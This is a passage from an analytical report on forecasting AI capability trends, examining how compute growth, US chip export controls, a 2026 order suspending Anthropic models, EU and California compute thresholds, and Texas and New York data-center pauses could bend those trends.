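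The bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data could make the delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to compute diminish as that bend suggests, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The slight curve barely improves the fit, but it has a large effect on the forecast, which applies it to far more compute than the data cover.

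The slowdown is also still a projection. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The main reason to expect slower growth is cost. AI investment is already approaching \$1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that continued scaling would require an even faster buildout.

### The parts that people decide

The value of $\gamma$ depends on how neural networks learn and how hard the tasks are, so economic policy can't change it. The difficulty of finding better algorithms is also largely a technical fact, although people choose which kinds of improvement to look for. The other components of the trend are decisions.

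The most obvious component of an AI trend line is growth in spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how far AI systems could speed up AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that developers' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not on current revenue, so the trend in compute partly reflects changes in what investors believe.

Developers also decide how much of their compute goes into the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some of the experiments, but Z.ai was also behind the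 frontier and its share was close to OpenAI's.

Staffing is another decision. The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. An appendix adds researchers, using Ho and Whitfill's estimate that they account for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI, where staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues at that pace, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring makes so little difference because extra researchers only affect algorithms, while compute also goes directly into training. By the same equation, a developer would have to increase its staff more than fivefold every year to make up for the slowdown by hiring alone.

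Other researchers give people more weight. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over several decades, while computing power doubled every two. They explain the gap by giving compute a weight of 0.2 in the production of research and labor 0.8, based on the share of R&D organizations' output that goes to payroll. Papers are a very different measure from time horizons, and the AI benchmarks in the same study doubled every two and a half to three years. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labor can replace compute, using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

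Finally, developers decide when to release a system. More training after the initial run could have made GPT-5 more capable but would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably led OpenAI to release it sooner. The model assumes no such delay between new compute and better released systems.

### Three ways a trend can fail

A changed input means one of the drivers grows at a new rate while everything else responds to it as before. If investors provide less money and developers buy fewer chips, $g_R$ falls, but the equation still works with the new figure for compute.

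A changed response occurs when people's reactions alter the relationship itself. For example, developers who can't get enough chips may move researchers from planning larger training runs to getting more out of small ones. The constant that links compute to horizons then changes, so the old equation will be wrong even if the forecaster knows exactly how much compute there will be.

When the measure changes, later points on the line no longer measure the same thing as earlier ones. METR might replace its tasks with harder ones, or developers might keep their best models for internal use. The line can then bend even if AI progress continues as before.

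Strictly speaking, Lucas's critique applies only to a changed response, not to a changed input. Which of the two has occurred depends on the relationship being fitted. The slope of a line fitted to dates partly reflects investors' decisions, so if a new law makes them cut spending, the slope changes and Lucas's objection applies. Whitfill and colleagues' equation has a separate term for compute, so the same cut changes only an input. Separating out compute therefore removes some of the trend's exposure to the critique, but it requires a forecast of compute.

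Suppose, for illustration, that the best system has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when its successors will reach a work-month, or 167 hours. The horizon would have to double $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ times.

| What happens | Doubling time | Time to reach a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7 months | 24 months |
| Compute growth halves | 14 months | 47 months |
| Compute growth halves, but hiring continues | 12.7 months | 43 months |
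| Compute growth halves, and researchers raise the yield of compute by a quarter | 11.2 months | 38 months |

The yield in the last row is the constant $\gamma(1+\lambda/\beta)$, the horizon growth that each unit of compute growth brings. If that is what happens, someone who extends the old line will expect the work-month 14 months too early. Someone who puts the slowdown into the old equation but ignores the response will expect it nine months too late.

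The response has this effect only if it continues. If researchers make their algorithms 25% more efficient once and then continue as before, the horizon becomes about 11% longer and reaches a work-month after 45 months instead of 47. A change in what is measured can be just as misleading. If progress doesn't slow but developers start holding back their best models for six months, a chart of public models will reach a work-month after 30 months instead of 24.

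### Would researchers respond?

The best evidence on this comes from research into the sources of algorithmic progress. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

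Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The researchers found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older type of network, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolate that two innovations whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

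This is a problem for $Y = F(AC)$, in which $A$ multiplies compute by the same factor at any scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimates but acknowledges that the gains may be larger for larger compute budgets. If they are, some of what looks like progress in algorithms is a result of growing compute, and it would slow if compute grew more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is $A \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute, so better algorithms always raise capability. In the alternative, capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100 in both models. Doubling $A$ then raises capability to 200 in the usual model but leaves it at 100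 in the alternative.

But they also suggest another explanation, very close to Lucas's argument. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and they could not have tested methods meant for far more compute than they had. If developers faced a lasting shortage of compute, they might look for different algorithms and find them. Academic groups with small budgets already do this to some extent.

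If so, data from a period of fast compute growth would make algorithmic progress look more dependent on compute than it would be during a shortage. We can't tell from the historical record, because compute grew throughout it. A 25% rise in yield is therefore only a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero if the dependence on scale comes from neural networks themselves rather than from what researchers were looking for.

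### The model's own regime

The compute model is open to the same objection as the trend line it replaces, because its constant is a ratio of two growth rates from 2018 to 2025, when money for chips was plentiful. For the doubling time to fall from seven months to four, the equation requires either compute growth 75% faster than before or a higher constant. Published compute figures are too sparse to show which happened, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that the constant can change even without a shortage.

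The assumption of a fixed split between training and experiments is also weak. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that dropping it adds an error term to the expression that $\gamma$ multiplies:

$$\left(s_E - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,s_C\right)(g_C - g_E)$$

Here $s_C$ and $s_E$ are the shares of R&D compute that go to training and to experiments. The error disappears if training and experiments grow at the same rate, or if the first bracket is zero. The researchers consider both conditions plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they use a training share of one-tenth. With that share and their value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the first bracket is about 0.8. Those shares are based on spending, and Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. But experiments would have to use chips less than one-ninth as efficiently to bring the bracket to zero.

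The forecast therefore depends on training and experiments growing together, which did not happen in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its R&D compute spending rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to a projected \$9 billion in 2025. Suppose a developer spends a tenth of its compute on final training runs and then quadruples its total compute. Compared with keeping the split fixed, the equations give about half as much horizon growth if the whole increase goes to experiments, and about a quarter more if it all goes to training.

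The model's main version assumes that only compute can improve algorithms, so it also rules out self-sustaining progress, in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute or more people. Whether compute sets such a limit is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one standard formula in which it does. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold.

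Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to that point. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out to about 9% a point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. METR's experiments in speeding up a small language model's training also suggest a limit, because AI agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

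Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, however, and it can weaken the link between compute and horizons well before progress becomes self-sustaining. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The 2025 model leaves out this use because it divides R&D compute into only training and experiments. A plain trend line may still forecast better than a model with this many uncertain parts, but forecasters need the model to know which numbers to check when the trend starts to change.

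## Export controls on chips and models

US export controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how AI progress responds to a shortage of compute. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, while developers in most of the world could still buy them, so researchers can compare the two groups. If capability depends on compute in a fixed way, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind.

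It is a messy experiment, because the rules kept changing:

- In late 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.
- In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports. It dropped the rule that May, two days before most of it was due to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
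- In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. In July it reversed that decision.
- In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity sold to US customers.
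- On November 16, 2026, BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad. Under the new rule, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes it, a data center anywhere in the world needs a license for its chips if it will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need one too.

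The day after that rule came out, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Chinese developers have therefore never faced a settled regime and have had good reason to expect further changes.

### How buyers, developers and Beijing responded

Buyers may start stockpiling long before a restriction takes effect. In July 2025, 16 months before the final rule, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft of the Southeast Asian restrictions and noted that chip shipments to Malaysia had surged. Companies such as Oracle were also building data centers there, so the surge doesn't prove stockpiling. Stockpiling changes an input, mainly its timing. A developer that usually buys 100,000 chips a year but stocks up for two years will buy 200,000 in one year and none in the next. The ban will then seem to have no effect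 until the extra chips are no longer enough.

Smuggling and overseas rental also change an input to the trend, the compute available to Chinese companies. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If a quarter is abroad, China's total is a third larger than the compute inside the country. Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) attributes this loophole to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and BIS didn't issue guidance against the practice until May 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's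 Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. He made the claim on social media, and it is weaker evidence than a customs record or a court case.

Renting chips abroad changes only the input to an equation that predicts capability from compute, since rented chips count the same as any others. But it changes the relationship itself in an equation that predicts Chinese compute from chip exports to China, because the same exports now go with more compute.

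The new limit on rental is low enough to matter. If 750 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than seven months to carry out the $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. They would need seven years for the $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5.

Chinese companies also worked harder on their own chips after the first controls, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports. This response changes another input to the trend, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. The US has tried to discourage this response too. In May 2025, BIS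 warned that using certain Huawei chips could violate its export controls.

After the United States loosened its controls, Chinese officials impeded sales because they wanted companies to use domestic chips. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) relays a report that Chinese officials had told some companies in January to expect approval only in special circumstances, such as university research. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had obtained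 only about 10,000 each.

Beijing's policy changes an input by reducing the number of chips that arrive. It is also a reaction to US policy, and a forecaster who considered only US rules would have expected the chips to flow in. The reaction is easier to understand if Chinese officials thought Washington might reverse its policy again, because they would then have had reason not to build an industry that depended on US permission.

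Training models more efficiently is the changed response closest to what Lucas had in mind. In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, the model consists of 896 specialized networks and uses only 16 of them for any given request. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture let K3 convert compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier.

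The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind as saying that Moonshot built its own training software because it didn't have enough chips. But Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year isn't unusual, and it doesn't show that scarcity made the company more inventive than its rivals. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer whose compute grows nearly fivefold a year improves its algorithms more than fourfold. Moonshot's figure covers only the architecture, so its total gain may be larger. K3 is also expensive to run, averaging \$0.94 a task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, close to the \$1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

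Developers can also get more from limited compute through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to conduct 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone can't explain K3's results. Distillation is a changed response to limited compute, and it ties a developer's progress to its rivals'. As US models improve, so do the answers available to copy, which could keep Chinese models a steady distance behind for as long as their developers have access to US models.

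Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks the controls also help explain why Chinese developers publish their models, because developers without enough chips to serve many customers can let others run the models instead. He gives this explanation a quarter of the weight and attributes the rest to Chinese officials underestimating the risks. Publishing a model doesn't change the developer's training compute or what that compute yields. It mostly affects measurement, because outsiders can test a published model thoroughly. If Chinese developers started keeping their best models private, a comparison of open and closed models would change.

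### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI compared training compute for leading language models from China and elsewhere, using data up to January 2025. Since late 2021, compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, the Chinese trend would have needed two years to reach the level that the trend elsewhere had already reached, which implies a gap of about eightfold ($2.9^2 \approx 8.4$).

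The export controls don't explain the slowdown behind this gap, because the Chinese trend slowed in October 2021, a year before they began. The analysis allowed each series at most one break, so it couldn't have shown whether the trend slowed again after the controls. The date of the break is also uncertain, since a slightly different version of the method puts it in April 2021, with Chinese growth of 3.5-fold a year afterward. With either date, a forecast that extended the earlier Chinese trend would have been wrong before the controls began.

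Several organizations have estimated the gap in capability. Epoch AI compares Chinese with US models, and open with closed models, on its Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking skills. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, a US government testing center, examines a single Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026.

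| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models, Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open behind closed models, Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open behind closed models, Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open behind closed models, AISI's cyber tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
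| Open behind closed models, AISI's cyber tests | Models released April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind US models, CAISI's tests | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |

The open-weight figures are an imperfect measure of China's lag. The leading open models of 2026 were Chinese, but in 2023 and 2024 Meta's Llama models were among the best open models. Epoch AI also counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it is not significantly worse. If the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the average lag in 2026 would be six months.

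Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune their models to the tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. On a public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 61%.

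The narrowing of the gap on cyber tasks may also be temporary. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it averaged 32% on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, compared with 76% for the leading US models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the US models completed 28.5.

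### What a fixed relationship would have predicted

Whitfill and colleagues' equation, in which capability growth is proportional to compute growth, gives a rough idea of what should have happened. The ratio of the two compute growth rates is $\ln 2.9/\ln 4.8 \approx 0.68$. In a year, Chinese developers would therefore make about 68% of the progress that their foreign rivals make, and their lag would grow by

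$$12\left(1-\frac{\ln 2.9}{\ln 4.8}\right) \approx 3.9 \text{ months a year.}$$

This assumes that Chinese developers learn only from their own experiments. If good algorithms spread to everyone at once, only the direct effect of training compute differs between the two groups. The lag then grows by $3.9/(1+\lambda/\beta)$ months a year, which is about two months a year with Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$.

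The midpoints of Epoch AI's two periods for open models are about 22 months apart. Over that time, a lag of three months should have grown to between seven and ten months, but the measured lag was four. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag should have grown by a few months in about a year, but it shrank.

DeepSeek shows the same pattern within one company. Epoch AI estimates that it used only 27% more compute to train V3.2, in December 2025, than to train V3 a year earlier. Its score on the Capabilities Index rose from 133 to 146, while the score of OpenAI's models rose from 143 to 154 over the same year. Part of DeepSeek's gain was a one-time catch-up, because V3 had no training in extended reasoning and OpenAI's model already did. Even so, DeepSeek's score rose much more than the growth in its compute would suggest.

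Tuning to public benchmarks can't explain the whole discrepancy unless it has become more common. If the true lag is always twice the measured one, the true lag grew from six months to eight, when the equation would have predicted between 10 and 13. But if developers tuned their models much more in 2026 than before, the true lag could have grown about as fast as predicted while the measured lag hardly changed.

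### Adaptation, leaks or a delayed effect?

Scarcity may have made Chinese developers more efficient, but these results don't establish that. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored five months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. But the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and a developer can produce a small, efficient model without facing scarcity. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model that took $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and scored 141. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the month before, had reached the same score with $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Moonshot was somewhat more efficient, but OpenAI, with far more chips, came close when it chose to build a small model.

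Followers can also copy what works, with or without export controls. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a follower that needed no experiments could in principle match the leader's model with about a tenth of the compute. Copying and distillation together could explain a steady lag even if followers had not become more inventive.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies got around the controls. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues that they can easily rent chips abroad, which makes part of the restrictions pointless. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue next year by \$44 billion to \$62 billion.

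Leaks in the controls help explain how Chinese compute kept growing, but not why Chinese models did so well with the compute they had. Analysts can estimate an open model's training compute from its size and training data, wherever the chips were, so the estimates already include rented chips. They leave out the compute that developers spent on experiments. If Chinese companies rented many chips for experiments, their total research compute may have grown faster than their training compute.

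The controls may also have more effect later. A week before Moonshot released K3, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." K3 made that judgment look hasty but didn't refute it, since K3 still fell short of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips bought before a ban keep working for years. A compute shortage may also hurt more as developers use AI agents for their own research, which takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's compute gives this reading some support, since it grew about 2.2-fold a year from V3 in December 2024 to V4-Pro in April 2026, less than the Chinese trend of 2.9-fold.

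Of these explanations, the idea that scarcity produced better methods has the weakest support. It is true only if Chinese developers improved faster than they would have with plenty of chips, and nobody can observe how they would have done in that case. The other two are easier to test. Data centers that already rent to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license, so the supply of rented chips should begin to shrink around February 2027. If leaks were sustaining Chinese progress, the lag should then grow, though not immediately. If the lag stays the same for a year or two, copying and efficiency become better explanations. The result will be hard to interpret because H200 shipments stopped in the same week and China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures.

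### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls can also apply to models. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled models above a compute threshold, but BIS never enforced it. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

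The order left Americans free to use both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut them off for everyone to be sure of complying. A company that doesn't know its users' nationality has few other options at short notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check nationality. A forecaster who knew the exact wording of the order, but not how the company would respond, would have underestimated its effect on American customers.

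Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way around a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from identifying software vulnerabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the order might result from a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that it wanted this done through a process set out in law.

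The interruption seems to have been short. By mid-July, evaluators were comparing Fable 5 with Kimi K3, and Fable 5 was one of only two models ahead of K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic kept the models' weights, its chips and its methods throughout, so a chart of the best model anyone had built would not have moved. A chart of the best model customers could use would have dropped on June 12 and recovered when access returned. A forecaster using that chart to track technical progress would have been wrong to fit a new growth rate to it, because the drop reflected a change in access rather than in technology.

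A lasting order could have slowed Anthropic's own progress, because its foreign researchers would have had to work without its best models and lost sales would have left less money for chips. Chinese developers would also have lost a source of answers to copy. If copying is why their lag has held steady at a few months, cutting off access to US models could widen it more than another round of chip controls would.

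## Regulation and limits on data centers

Export controls restrict who may buy chips or use a model, while domestic regulation applies to a country's own developers. Domestic regulation can disturb an AI trend by delaying releases, making an input more expensive, or changing what developers choose to build.

A mandatory review before release mostly affects the measured trend, and developers' own progress need not slow. Suppose time horizons double every four months and every model has to wait three months before release. The best public model's horizon is then about 40% shorter than it would otherwise be, because $2^{-3/4} \approx 0.59$. Once every model waits equally long, the trend returns to its old growth rate. The slope changes permanently only if reviews keep getting longer.

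A rule that raises costs changes an input, and again a single increase has less effect than one might expect. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a new rule makes each unit 20% more expensive, developers on fixed budgets buy a sixth less, which sets the trend back by less than two months. To cut annual growth from fourfold to twofold, the rule would have to double the cost of compute every year, relative to the path it would otherwise have followed.

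A rule that covers only some models gives developers a reason to build models it doesn't cover. Lucas described this kind of failure, in which a fitted trend breaks because people respond differently under a new policy. The clearest example in AI is a law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute.

### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission can fine providers only from August 2, 2026, according to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025). Models put on the market before the duties began have until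 August 2027 to comply, which gave developers a reason to release early, much as buyers stockpile chips before a ban.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that also had more than \$500 million in revenue the year before.

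Neither threshold corresponds closely to capability. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, but by Epoch's rough estimates, GPT-5's compute is between the two thresholds and Kimi K2.5's is below both. But the legal count may include computation that these estimates leave out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

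The guidelines also let developers leave out of their count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any parent model whose knowledge they distill into a smaller one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

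### Staying under the threshold

Distillation shows how a developer could use these exclusions. The Commission approximates the training compute of a large language model as

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters writes a tenth of that text. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so this adds $2 \times 10^{24}$. The total of $8 \times 10^{24}$ is below the EU threshold even if training the parent took $10^{26}$. If the developer never releases the parent, a chart of public models will show only the small one.

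Developers could also move effort into inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a request. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the AI Act's threshold ignores inference, as did the $10^{26}$ threshold in a since-revoked US executive order. If many developers made this switch, training compute would flatten while capability kept rising, and Whitfill and colleagues' equation would wrongly predict a slowdown.

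The switch is expensive, though, because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. In the 2025 example, each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 22 times as much inference. A developer that planned to spend \$100 million on training and \$100 million on inference would save \$90 million by cutting the training run to a tenth, but its inference bill would rise to more than \$2 billion. The switch could make sense for a model that a few customers use on very valuable problems, but hardly for a popular chatbot, unless the law made crossing the threshold extremely costly.

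The case for avoidance rests on what is technically possible, without a measured example of a developer that shrank a training run to escape a law. Developers have moved compute toward inference, and Erben and colleagues think this has weakened the link between initial training compute and capability. But developers had a commercial reason for the shift, since models that reason for longer give better answers. OpenAI apparently used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but this is weak evidence of avoidance. GPT-5's estimated training compute is still more than six times the EU threshold, and California adopted its law only after the model's release.

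*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Both forecasts would be too high if many developers kept their models below the threshold to avoid regulation.

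An economist would look for a cluster of models just below the threshold as a sign that developers were avoiding it. That cluster would be hard to see, because most leading developers no longer publish training compute and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A model reported at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could have used between about $6 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{25}$.

### Texas and New York

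Limits on electricity could affect AI trends more directly, because they restrict an input instead of imposing duties on a finished model. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told state regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the main grid until they had audited the projects waiting to join it. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record demand is 91 gigawatts.

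The grid operator also postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Two weeks after the governor's letter, Cobler described the audit plans in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

The 474 gigawatts greatly overstate how much computing power the pause held back. Developers can request power at several sites and build at only one, and a 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) also notes that the pause may not cover about 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own power. A developer that installs its own generators may pay more for electricity but still gets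 its compute. Under draft rules, a large project that left the queue would get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit.

Three weeks earlier, on July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts construction of data centers larger than 50 megawatts for up to a year. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) explains that her order has wider exemptions than a one-year moratorium the legislature passed in June. The legislature's bill would also impose permanent rules, such as 90% renewable energy by 2040. One lawmaker who voted for it thought negotiations with the governor could last until December.

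A 50-megawatt data center is still large enough to train a frontier model. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run about 36,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in less than three months. The order therefore limits how much capacity developers can add in New York, but a developer could train a model above that threshold in a data center too small for the order to cover.

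Developers are also likely to build elsewhere. *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* (Higgins) quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, predicting that data centers will move to states with more favorable rules. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that they might move abroad. Castro opposed the moratorium, but both predictions are plausible. A trend in New York's computing capacity could then break while the national trend hardly changed.

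Suppose a six-month pause stopped all new data center capacity in Texas, which would otherwise have provided a fifth of the country's additions, and no projects moved to other states. The country would lose a tenth of a year's additions, a delay of about five weeks. Relocation would shorten the delay, but developers would have far fewer places to go if many states paused at once, so the effect of one state's pause is a poor guide to the effect of a national one. Lenders who expect pauses to spread might also start charging more for projects in states that have no pause.

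### What happened to nuclear power

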